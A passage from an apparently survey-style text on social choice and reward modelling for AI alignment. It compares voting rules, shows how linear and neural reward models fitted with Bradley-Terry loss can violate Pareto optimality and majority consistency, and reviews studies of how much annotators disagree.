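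In the noise model given earlier for Borda, an annotator's ranking becomes half as likely with each swap needed to bring the best response to the top. The number of swaps therefore measures both the distance to consensus and the improbability of a vote, so Borda passes. Plurality also passes, with replaced ballots in place of swaps. Kemeny fails because it violates reinforcement for winners, which any such likelihood rule satisfies. Whether Kemeny or Borda does better therefore depends on whether the developer wants a whole ranking or a winner.

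Even for whole rankings, Borda's failure depends on adding up the annotators' distances. Let d(v, r) instead be the square root of the sum of squared displacements used earlier for Borda. Unlike that sum, d satisfies the triangle inequality, because it is the straight-line distance between two lists of places. Suppose we combine the annotators' distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is also a norm. The nearest shared ranking is then the Borda order. The same d gives Borda's noise model, with P(v | r) proportional to e^(−d²). This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only sums. Statisticians use squared errors all the time, even if a defender of the test can reply that sums are simpler.

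The joint test is also easier to pass than it looks. Any distance d that treats the responses alike gives a noise model through the formula e^(−d), so the rule that returns the nearest shared ranking under d passes automatically. For example, the rule built from the odd distance that yields plurality's winner passes in full and puts A first for the nineteen annotators. The two justifications are hardly independent when both come from the same function. Kemeny's advantage over that rule is its more believable noise model, which it had before anyone applied the joint test.

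### Justifying one outcome at a time

Perhaps a developer doesn't need to defend a rule for every possible profile. Boixel and Endriss proposed in 2020 that software should justify a single outcome on a single profile by searching for a set of axioms, and particular applications of them, from which the outcome follows step by step. At least one rule must satisfy all the axioms, since contradictory axioms would justify anything.

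For the nineteen annotators, one can justify C by using the groups into which Saari's method divides them:

1. Six annotators form two Condorcet cycles. The rule treats annotators alike and responses alike, so these six produce a three-way tie.
2. Ten annotators form five pairs with opposite rankings. By cancellation, they also produce a three-way tie.
3. The other three rank BCA, CBA and CBA. The first two produce a tie between B and C, because swapping B and C leaves their votes unchanged and both annotators prefer B and C to A.
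4. The last annotator alone would make C win, by faithfulness.
5. By reinforcement, the combined group elects the only response that wins in every part, which is C.

A can also be justified. If only first choices may count, eighteen of the annotators produce a tie, with six first places for each response. The remaining annotator puts A first, so A wins by reinforcement. The justification for B takes one step, because B is the Condorcet winner. Borda, plurality and Copeland satisfy the three sets of axioms, so none of the sets is contradictory.

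Such justifications are still useful. They are short enough to show to an annotator whose preferred response lost, and they make it clear where people disagree. Someone who objects to A doesn't need to study voting theory to reject the premise that only first choices count. But a developer could justify whichever response they wanted by using cancellation for one prompt and the Condorcet condition for the next. To prevent this, somebody would have to fix the axioms in advance.

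### Leaving the choice to a procedure

If arguments can't settle which rule is right, people might still agree on a fair way to choose one. Risse (2003), in *Democracy and Social Choice*, defends the multiplicity thesis, that different decision methods can be reasonable in the same circumstances. So some people lose who would have won under another, equally reasonable method. Risse holds that this does not undermine the common justifications of democracy. That seems right, because citizens can accept losing a vote without believing that the voting rule was the only reasonable one. They do need some assurance that nobody chose the rule to defeat them.

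The multiplicity thesis doesn't make every rule reasonable. Hardly anyone would defend choosing the response that is ranked last most often. But the thesis needs some account of what makes a rule reasonable, and Saari has complained that Risse's use of "reasonable" lacks substance. Modest axioms, such as treating people alike and respecting unanimity, could supply part of that account. A procedure would then choose among the remaining rules.

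Annotators currently have no such role, and many people who will use the model or live with its effects never take part. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose starting with everyone the system affects. If developers can't ask them all, they could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. The people affected could also elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals might need someone to speak for them.

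Conitzer and colleagues also want the aggregation rule to be an explicit step in training. In one version, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, a named rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the collective ranking. In another, developers train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, simulate the ratings of a representative population, and combine them. In both versions, people can see the rule and object to it. However, they don't specify which rule to use. In their example with 23 voters, Borda returns the ranking CBA, the single transferable vote returns ABC, and ranked pairs returns BCA.

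Openness also has a drawback, because people who know the rule can exploit it. Suppose three evaluators think a response deserves 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, and the rule takes the average. The first evaluator can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. Conitzer and colleagues note that taking the median instead removes this incentive, since the result stays at 6. They also note that ignorance of the rule can reduce manipulation but often can't be relied on. A legitimate procedure would probably have to publish the rule anyway, which is a reason to choose one that is hard to exploit.

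Choosing a rule openly isn't enough if annotators decide much of the outcome before the rule applies. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare annotators to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. They took pairs of responses from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. For each pair, they had GPT-4o label which response, if either, each of 21 principles favoured, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. On the rest, either some principles favoured one response and none opposed it, or no principle favoured either.

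Even where the principles agreed, annotators chose the other response in 28.9 per cent of cases on HH-RLHF and 14.4 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is too strong because the figures also reflect GPT-4o's mistakes and how it interpreted the principles. Annotators may also have had good reasons that weren't among the 21 principles. GPT-4o's own preferences departed from the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, which is to be expected because GPT-4o also supplied the consensus.

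Buyl and colleagues' larger point doesn't depend on the exact rates. Courts give reasons that other courts can review, but a comparison records only the annotator's choice. They argue that delegating so much discretion is legitimate only with similar controls: a clear framework for applying principles, openness about decisions, human review, and a way to revise decisions in response to feedback. Replacing annotators with written principles doesn't remove the need for these controls. As Halpern and colleagues note in their survey, someone has to combine people's views about which principles to include, and someone or something has to resolve conflicts between the principles. Buyl and colleagues measure how strongly annotators favour each principle by fitting scores with the same logistic formula that reward models use, so even a check on annotators' discretion can involve a choice about aggregation.

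### Choosing a rule for choosing rules

An assembly that votes on whether to use Borda or Copeland needs a voting rule for that vote. It then has to choose that rule too, and so on without end. One could try to stop the regress by looking for a rule that would choose itself.

Koray (2000), *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems*, formally defines self-selectivity for rules that pick a single winner. Suppose everyone knows which response each rule would choose and ranks the rules by how much they like those responses. A rule is self-selective if it picks itself when people use it to choose between itself and rival rules.

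Suppose the nineteen annotators have to choose between plurality, Borda and Copeland, which pick responses A, C and B respectively. Each annotator ranks the rules by the responses they pick, so every rule chooses itself, and this test doesn't single one out. If plurality is removed, Borda is the same as majority vote, and ten of the nineteen prefer B to C, so Borda chooses Copeland. Borda therefore chooses itself only when plurality is also on the list, even though plurality's winner, A, loses to both other responses.

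Copeland does better here because B is a Condorcet winner, but it too can choose another rule over itself. In a Condorcet cycle with three annotators, whichever response a rule picks, two of the three prefer the same other response. A rule that decides between two options by majority vote, as Copeland does, will therefore choose a rival that picks that other response.

For a rule to choose itself in every case, its choice must not depend on the other rivals on the list, which is close to Arrow's independence condition. Koray proves an exact link for rules that treat all responses alike and elect any response that everyone ranks first. Such a rule chooses itself against all rivals if and only if it satisfies Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Only dictatorships do so. A dictatorship chooses itself because no other rule gives the dictator a better result.

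One way to avoid this problem is to limit the rival rules. Koray and Slinko (2008) show in *Self-selective social choice functions* that some rules other than dictatorships are self-selective if a constitution rules out inefficient rules. Allowing only one rival at a time doesn't help, however. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025) prove in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* that a rule that treats all options alike survives every two-way vote on replacing it if and only if it survives against any set of rivals. They also show that majority voting is the only democratic and stable rule whenever there is what they call a strong Condorcet winner. A supporter of Borda will find this unpersuasive, because a test that compares one rule with one rival already treats pairwise majorities as decisive.

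Self-selectivity may also be too strict a demand for reward modelling, because the theory assumes that people know what outcome each rule would produce. A developer chooses a rule for thousands of prompts, most of which nobody has seen, and an annotator may be in the majority on tone but in the minority on length. People who can't tell which rule will favour them have more reason to judge the rules on their general merits, so they may agree more easily. In practice the regress stops once enough people accept some procedure, though their acceptance doesn't prove that their rule is best.

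### Keeping several rewards

A developer could instead postpone the choice by training several reward models that represent different preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted set of rewards. For each pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards that favour y over z should match the share of annotators who do. Let p(y, z) be that share and q(y, z) the total weight. The set is ε-calibrated if the average of (q − p)² over prompts and pairs of responses is at most ε.

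A small set of rewards can be enough. If a developer drew k annotators at random and kept a reward for each, the expected squared error on any pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of annotators who prefer the first option. That is at most 1/(4k), so twenty-five rewards would keep the average to 0.01 or less, an error of at most about ten percentage points on a typical pair. Developers can't observe anyone's full reward, so Halpern and colleagues train the rewards one at a time, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones.

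On four datasets, two to four rewards matched the vote shares better than any single reward could by only picking a winner for each pair. The gains levelled off at about six rewards. The comparison somewhat favors the method because it ignores the size of a single reward's score differences, which a Bradley-Terry reward also uses to predict vote shares. The results still show that a few rewards can preserve information about disagreement that one ranking loses.

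Very different sets can fit the same votes, however. Both of these match the nineteen annotators exactly on every pair:

| Ranking given by the reward | Weight in one set | Weight in another set |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 7/19 |
| ACB | 7/19 | 0 |
| BCA | 10/19 | 3/19 |
| CAB | 2/19 | 2/19 |
| CBA | 0 | 7/19 |

The rewards that put B first have 53 per cent of the weight in one set and 16 per cent in the other, while 32 per cent of annotators put B first. Halpern and colleagues accept that pairwise votes cannot identify the underlying preferences.

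Calibration could also require rewards that represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the worst outliers without losing too much accuracy, but they count a reward as an outlier only if it disagrees with annotators more than twice as often as the best possible reward does, plus a margin. In HelpSteer2, one of the four datasets, the average majority was 74 per cent, so even the best reward disagrees with annotators about 26 per cent of the time, and an outlier has to disagree with them more than half the time. A developer still has to decide whether less extreme views should be represented.

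The developer faces the choice of rule again when using the rewards. Halpern and colleagues say that calibration alone doesn't determine how to use them, and describe three options, each with a separate language model for every reward. The system can show the user several models' answers or merge them into one, let the user choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. Merging answers requires a way to decide what to include. Random choice is itself a voting rule, and it would produce B at very different rates for the two sets in the table. Letting users choose comes closest to avoiding the need for a rule, and works well when an answer affects only the person who asked, as with tone or length.

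Random choice and letting users choose a model don't work when the answer affects other people. If rewards with 15 per cent of the weight favour answering a dangerous request, a model that follows a reward drawn at random by weight would answer it about one time in seven, and a user who could choose a model would choose one that answers. Halpern and colleagues recognise that, on highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the range of opinion. But annotators also disagree about whether to refuse, and for such prompts the developer still needs one rule for everybody.

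## Whether the guarantees hold in a trained reward model

Whether a developer chooses a rule by argument or by a fair procedure, the theorems in its favour describe what it does with a table of rankings. A reward model instead computes each score from features of the text, so responses with similar features get similar scores. This lets it score responses that nobody has judged, but it also means that the model cannot produce some rankings, and training with the usual loss can result in a poor choice among those it can produce.

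### Which rankings a reward model can produce

A common design, described in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, uses a language model to turn a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, the features, and a thin final layer to turn the features into a score. If the final layer is linear, the score is

r(y) = θ · x(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + … + θ_d x_d(y),

where x(y) is the response's list of d features and θ is a list of weights learned in training.

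Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example of the rankings a linear reward excludes. Three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0, and a negative weight reverses that order. Only these two of the six possible orders are available, so the middle response can never come first.

Suppose the feature is length and the three responses are those that the nineteen annotators ranked. The Bradley-Terry fit then depends on which response has the middle length:

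| Middle response | Available rankings | Ranking that the fit selects |
|---|---|---|
| A | BAC, CAB | CAB |
| B | ABC, CBA | CBA |
| C | ACB, BCA | BCA |

At θ = 0, the slope of the loss depends only on the difference between the Borda counts of the shortest and longest responses, so the fit ranks the one with the higher count first. The Kemeny rule, restricted to the available rankings, gives the same results. When A has the middle length, B comes last even though it is the Condorcet winner.

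More features make more rankings available. With two features, θ is a vector in a plane. As the vector turns through a full circle, two responses swap places only when it is at right angles to the line between them, which happens twice for each pair. So m responses have at most m(m − 1) available rankings. That is all six possible rankings for three responses, but only 90 of more than 3.6 million for ten.

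Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear layer with d features can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless the responses' features are arranged in some special way. Reward models have hundreds or thousands of features, so nine responses to one prompt are not a problem by themselves. But the same weights must be used for every prompt. For data like OpenAI's for InstructGPT, with about 33,000 prompts and at least four responses to each, a linear layer would need at least 99,000 features to produce every combination of rankings.

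Linear rewards can also fail to rank a compromise first, even when a majority of annotators prefers it to each alternative. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* gives an example with seven responses and three features. Six of the responses have the value 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and the seventh has the value ¼ on all three. Each of three annotators cares mainly about a different feature, so each has a different favourite and ranks the seventh response second. The seventh beats every other response by at least two votes to one, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But no linear reward can rank it first, because its score is (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4. That is always less than the size of the largest weight, and one of the other six responses scores exactly that much.

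Nasipuri and colleagues give a general test for whether a linear reward can satisfy a list of required preferences. No linear reward can satisfy them all if the feature differences sum to zero when each preference is counted zero or more times, with at least one preference counted. Suppose B has the middle length in the earlier example. The ranking BCA then requires B to beat C, a difference of −1 in length, and C to beat A, a difference of 2. Counting the first preference twice and the second once makes the sum zero. So 2(r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) is zero whatever the weight on length, and the two reward gaps cannot both be positive.

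### How the usual loss can reverse a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* calls its setting linear social choice. Each annotator has their own list of weights, as in Dai and Fleisig's model, and the rule must also return a ranking that some list of weights produces. Pareto optimality is always achievable here, because if every annotator prefers y to z, averaging their weights also gives y the higher score. So the lack of a suitable reward can't justify a rule that reverses a unanimous preference.

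The paper considers rules that choose θ to minimise

Σ n(y, z) ℓ(r(z) − r(y)),

where n(y, z) is the number of annotators who prefer y to z and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss is the case ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t). Suppose that ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere, and that it is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The theorem states that the rule then violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency on some profile. It also covers the exponential and hinge losses, two common alternatives. With freely set scores, the Bradley-Terry fit never violates Pareto optimality, because it follows the Borda order.

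The proof uses six responses in two groups of near-copies. To make it concrete, call the two features length and accuracy, each measured from some baseline:

| Response | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 2 − ε | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 1 − ε | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −ε | δε |

Here ε is small and δ is between 0 and 1. A majority of annotators rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The others care only about brevity and rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The published proof gives the majority weights of (1, 1), which would put c above c′. Nasipuri and colleagues mention that the proof contains a wrong value that can be corrected, and weights of (1, K) with K greater than 1/δ produce the intended ranking.

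Let ε be 0.1 and δ be ½, and suppose two annotators have weights (1, 3) and the third has (−1, 0). All three prefer c′ to c because c′ is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate. The Bradley-Terry fit gives length a weight of about 0.42 and accuracy a weight of about 0.09, so c′ scores 0.04 less than c. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the two annotators who agree are a majority and a linear reward could have produced their ranking.

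The fit goes wrong because the large differences between responses determine the weights. Without the near-copies, the annotators split two to one on each pair among a, b and c, and the loss is lowest when the three scores are equally spaced, at 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Length alone produces this spacing, so accuracy gets no weight, even though two of the three annotators care about it most. Adding the near-copies changes the weights only a little, because c and c′ are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss.

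Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute this to a limit on the overall size of the weights. They show that it can happen with even one annotator if training imposes such a limit. Suppose the annotator cares much more about the second feature than the first, but one response is far ahead of the other two on the first feature, and those two barely differ on anything. The fit then puts nearly all its weight on the first feature and can rank the two similar responses the wrong way round. Disagreement between annotators has the same effect even without an explicit limit, because a large gap in scores lowers the loss for annotators who agree with it and raises it for those who don't. The best fit therefore keeps the gaps moderate.

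### A rule designed for linear rewards

Fitting the reward to majority labels solves half of the problem. If the majority preferences form a ranking that a linear reward can produce, scaling up that reward's weights brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum possible value. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, which keeps its loss higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* uses this argument to prove that the method satisfies pairwise majority consistency.

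However, the paper also proves that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates Pareto optimality on some profile. The proof resembles the example with the compromise. One of nine responses, the compromise, beats each of the others by majority, but no linear reward can put it first, so the rule ranks some other response above it. Whichever response that is, there is a profile of five annotators with the same majorities in which all five prefer the compromise to it. The rule gives the same ranking for all of these profiles, so it reverses a unanimous preference in at least one. Majority labels are therefore a limited remedy, since the result of Xiao and colleagues that supports them assumed that scores can be set freely.

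The paper proposes a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which works as follows:

1. List every pair of responses on which all annotators agree. The final ranking must respect these preferences.
2. Count how many majority contests each response wins.
3. Go through the responses from most wins to fewest, and give first place to the first one that some linear reward can put there while respecting the unanimous preferences.
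4. Keep that response in first place and fill second place in the same way, then continue down the ranking.

The procedure tests whether a response can take a place by looking for weights θ such that r(y) is at least r(z) + 1 for every pair in which y has to come above z. (The 1 only sets the scale.) This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, and the number of programs grows at most with the square of the number of responses. If all annotators have linear preferences, the procedure can always fill every place, because some weights produce each annotator's own ranking, and that ranking respects every unanimous preference.

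For the six responses above, the rule returns the majority's ranking, with c′ above c. For the nineteen annotators, with A in the middle on length, it returns BAC, the reverse of the Bradley-Terry ranking.

The rule satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and winner monotonicity, and it ranks a majority's favourite first. But it fails reinforcement for whole rankings. Kemeny restricted to the available rankings satisfies reinforcement but not Pareto optimality, which ordinary Kemeny satisfies. Further requiring it to respect unanimous preferences restores Pareto optimality but loses reinforcement. An axiomatic argument for Kemeny therefore doesn't carry over to its linear version.

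A developer also rarely knows the majority preference on every pair. The paper suggests estimating it from a sample, or first fitting a list of weights to each annotator's comparisons. Even then, the rule returns only a ranking of the responses in the data. Many lists of weights produce that ranking, but they can differ in the score gaps between those responses and in the scores they give new ones. The four axioms don't determine which list to use.

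### More flexible models and more even data

One might hope that a more flexible reward would avoid these failures. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their construction is easiest to follow in the linear case, where it needs only four responses. Two annotators want only more of the first feature, and one wants only more of the second. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the responses could have the features

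(0, 0), (δ, δ), (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.76).

All three annotators prefer (δ, δ) to (0, 0), since it has slightly more of both features. In every other pair, the response with more of the first feature has less of the second, by a larger amount. If δ is tiny, the fit gives both features a weight close to −1. The last two responses then score about 0.52 and 0.88, which match the votes as well as any scores can. But the fit also scores (δ, δ) below (0, 0), although nobody wants less of either feature.

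A polynomial can bend between the responses, so the general construction adds enough responses that a polynomial achieving the best scores cannot bend. For degree d it uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for a neural network with one hidden layer, though only for Pareto optimality. The network sums d units, each flat on one side of a line and sloped on the other. The theorem requires the network's parameters to stay within a finite range. The construction uses 27 responses when d is 2 and about 1.5 million when d is 100. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind language models.

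They also show that better data can help. A linear annotator's choice between y and z depends only on the direction of x(y) − x(z). Suppose the comparisons cover all directions evenly, these differences all have the same length, and at least two annotators have different preferences. Then a linear reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of similar losses, satisfies Pareto optimality. This holds for all possible responses, including those nobody has compared.

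The proof relies on symmetry. With perfectly even data, the loss from each annotator depends only on the size of θ and its angle to that annotator's weights, and it falls as the angle shrinks. If θ reversed a unanimous preference, turning it towards the direction everybody prefers could shrink its angle to every annotator's weights at once. That would lower the total loss, so the original θ wasn't the best fit.

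The lengths of the differences matter as well as their directions. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case with two groups of annotators in which the directions are perfectly even, but the differences are longer in some directions than in others. The fitted reward then reverses a preference that all the annotators share. Developers could fix this by dividing each difference by its length before fitting. Covering the directions evenly is harder, since a language model produces some kinds of variation far more often than others. Developers might have to give some comparisons more weight or collect new ones.

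Whether a set of comparisons is evenly spread also depends on the features. Multiplying one feature by ten changes which set is evenly spread, even though the available rankings stay the same. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether there is a meaningful standard of evenness. A developer who rebalances the data has to decide which differences between texts matter, much like one who weights responses to protect against near-copies.

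Majority consistency can still fail with perfectly even data. If 51 per cent of annotators have one list of weights and 49 per cent have another, majority consistency over all possible comparisons requires the reward to follow the 51 per cent completely, and to switch to the other group if 2 per cent change sides. The Bradley-Terry fit instead moves gradually between the two as the groups' shares change. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here, and it seems a poor way to share one model between two groups of nearly equal size. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits them with enforcing both majority consistency and Pareto optimality by reweighting the loss, but their theorem recovers only Pareto optimality.

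### Paying for the axioms with slack

Nasipuri and colleagues don't assume that annotators have linear preferences or that developers control the data. Instead, they add a separate correction, called slack, to the score of each response:

r(y) = θ · x(y) + s(y).

With enough slack any ranking is possible, so they look for the smallest total that satisfies the axioms. Their linear program minimises Σ |s(y)| subject to

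θ · (x(y) − x(z)) + s(y) − s(z) ≥ η

for every pair in which y must come above z. The number η is the smallest gap that counts as a preference, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. (Otherwise, in many cases, one could avoid slack just by making the weights huge.)

The required preferences are the majority preferences, which include all the unanimous ones. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method orders the responses by how many pairwise contests they lose, fewest first, and drops the majority preferences that contradict this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because a response that everyone prefers to another also loses fewer contests. A Condorcet winner loses none, so it comes first.

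In the example where B has the middle length, a linear reward cannot produce the majority ranking BCA. The smallest total slack that allows this ranking is 1.5η, all added to B, with a weight of η/2 on length. The scores are then 2η for B, η for C and 0 for A. The linear part alone still ranks the responses CBA.

Nasipuri and colleagues prove that the smallest total slack for m responses is at most η times m²/4, rounded down, and that some cases require at least half of this. For ten responses, the bound is 25η. They point out that, for any number of responses, a small enough η keeps the total slack below a fixed amount. This offers limited reassurance, because setting every weight to zero and spacing the slacks η apart reaches the bound without using the features at all. Slack measures how far a profile is from linear only when compared with η. Positive slack doesn't prove that linear rewards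 can't satisfy the axioms, since η may be larger than the best gap they can achieve.

A bigger limitation is that slack exists only for responses in the data, so the developer has to use the linear part alone to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second term to the program:

λ Σ max(0, η − θ · (x(y) − x(z))).

This penalises the weights whenever they don't produce the required gap alone. A larger λ makes the linear part match the required preferences more closely and usually requires more slack, but the total never exceeds (η + Δ√d) × m²/4, where Δ is the largest distance between the features of two responses in a required pair.

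The full reward, including the slack, always satisfies the axioms, but the linear part, which is the part a developer can use on new responses, may not. Because the required preferences depend only on the direction of each majority, the theorem about rules of that kind applies to the linear part. It implies that, for every value of λ, the linear part reverses a unanimous preference on some profile.

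### Coarse features and majority cycles

All the axioms above concern rankings, but developers usually judge a reward model by its loss. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* examines how much of the loss comes from the features and how much from disagreements that no single reward can represent. Let p(y, z) again be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The features may give several responses the same values, so let q(y, z) be the average share over all pairs that have the same features as y and z. The amount by which the loss exceeds its lowest conceivable value is then exactly

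E[KL(p ‖ q)] + E[KL(q ‖ σ(r(y) − r(z)))].

The first term is the information lost when different responses have the same features. The second is the error from fitting one score per response to the preferences the features still capture, which can be positive because scores can't represent a cycle of preferences.

The paper illustrates this with three responses in a cycle. Two thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. The responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third responses the same score, so it predicts an even split where the true split is two to one. A model that uses both features can tell all three responses apart, but to match the annotators' preferences, it would need each response to score log 2 higher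 than the next one in the cycle. Those gaps would add up to 3 log 2, but score gaps around a cycle must add up to zero.

Adding the second feature moves the loss from the first term to the second but leaves the total at about 0.038. With only the first feature, the average share is one half for every visible pair, so the second term is zero. With both features, the first term is zero, and the best reward gives all three responses equal scores.

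The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound for the total, on the condition that the reward's predictions are never more extreme than q:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (l²/2)P, with l = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

Here e is the average of (p − q)², and P is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority share is at least ½ + δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided vote. In the example with both features and δ = 1/6, the bound is about 0.012, roughly a third of the true value. As the features become finer, e never rises, and the paper proves a lower bound on P that never falls. It concludes that an intermediate level of detail may be best.

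The bounds don't establish that an intermediate number of features is best, because they describe the two terms separately. If the final layer can compute any function of the features, a model with finer features can give the same scores as before without using the extra detail, so its lowest achievable loss can't be higher. The paper reports experiments in which an intermediate number of features did best, but that result must come from something else, such as limited data or imperfect fitting. The theorem does support the weaker claim that when annotators' preferences contain cycles with clear majorities, no choice of features removes all of the loss, and a developer can hide the cycles only by choosing features that leave out differences annotators care about.

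The paper also considers repeated training, in which developers make high-reward responses more likely and then refit both the features and the reward. It proves that neither the information lost nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next, and that the process settles only when every response still in use has the same reward. The second result is not evidence that training finds bad features. However good the features are, repeatedly multiplying each response's probability by e^(βr) keeps changing the probabilities until all the rewards are equal.

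### How far the counterexamples apply to large models

The theorems prove that failures exist but don't show that they are common. Each proof arranges the responses so that two of them differ slightly and everyone prefers the same one, while the rest of the data pushes the reward to favor the other. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* describes its results as theoretical and doesn't claim that its rule outperforms current methods.

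Large reward models also differ from the models in most of these theorems, because developers usually train the features together with the final layer. A big enough network could learn a feature that separates c from c′, or even score each training response independently of the others. In that extreme case, it would respect every unanimous preference in the training data if annotators had compared all pairs equally often. The counterexamples for networks also grow quickly with the number of units. The one for 100 units has about 1.5 million responses, while OpenAI's data for InstructGPT had at most about 300,000. But nobody has ruled out smaller counterexamples, so this doesn't prove that large reward models are safe from them.

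But a model that fits every training comparison separately would memorise individual opinions, since most comparisons have only one annotator, and it might still score new responses badly. A useful reward model has to generalise from some responses to others, which is how the counterexamples arise. For example, if annotators usually prefer longer answers because these contain more information, a model might give too low a score to an answer that is both shorter and better. A larger network can avoid this mistake on responses in its training data. For new responses, only the theorem about evenly spread comparisons offers a guarantee, and it assumes fixed features and linear preferences.

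Restricting the reward to a linear function of features weakens some justifications more than others. The estimation argument still holds if annotators share one standard that the features can express and make the errors that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, because a linear fit then converges to that standard as the data grow. For the welfare argument, a linear model can still represent the average of annotators' utilities if those utilities are linear, although training with the usual loss may not recover it. Arguments that a Condorcet winner must come first are weakened more, because a linear model may be unable to rank that response first whatever loss is used.

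Unanimous preferences can matter even if forty annotators rarely all agree on a pair, because the voters can be principles instead of people, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out. If a company trains a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, one response will often be better than another on all three counts, and few people would accept a reward that ranked the worse one higher. Even a small error in the reward can matter, since at β = 20 the gap of 0.04 between c and c′ roughly doubles the odds of the response that everybody likes less. A developer can look for such errors by setting aside pairs on which all the annotators or principles agree and counting how many the trained model ranks in the wrong order.

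## How much annotators disagree and how often the rules differ

If annotators always agreed, plurality, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny would all pick the same response. How much the choice of rule matters depends on how often annotators disagree, how closely they split, and whether they disagree by mistake or because they want different things.

### How often annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, annotators compared the two responses directly. In HelpSteer2, they scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the difference between the scores.

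| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Pairs on which annotators disagreed | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs on which each response had a strong supporter | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, so both figures are low. The disagreement rates exclude pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference.

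However, these rates don't show how evenly people split. If 90 per cent of people prefer the same response on each pair, four annotators drawn at random will still disagree on about 34 per cent of pairs (ignoring ties). A dataset with a disagreement rate of 39 per cent could therefore consist largely of pairs on which a large majority agrees, and the choice of rule makes little difference on those pairs.

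Datasets can also understate how much annotators disagree. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the most contested examples, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to restore.

### Whether annotators make mistakes or want different things

To find out why annotators disagreed, the same researchers read samples of contested pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair. Differences in length were a cause in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation were a cause in 20 and 22 per cent, and errors in a response in 14 and 24 per cent. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

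That is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. Two responses often differ in length, so a length difference in a contested pair may not be why people disagreed. Applying the same categories to pairs on which annotators agreed would show whether such differences are more common in contested pairs. Three of the researchers also independently labelled another 50 examples from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6.

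*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey that looked at values directly. It covered 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose the best of four responses to each. For most prompts, three of the responses represented the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, such as traditional to secular. The researchers averaged each person's choices to place them on the scale. In every country, scores clustered around the middle, but many people fell clearly on each side.

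This pattern alone doesn't prove that people's values differ. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two main scales, each person's score on a scale would be based on about seven choices. People who chose at random would also cluster around the middle, and some would score well to one side by luck. A better test would check whether people who chose traditional answers on half of the prompts also chose them on the other half.

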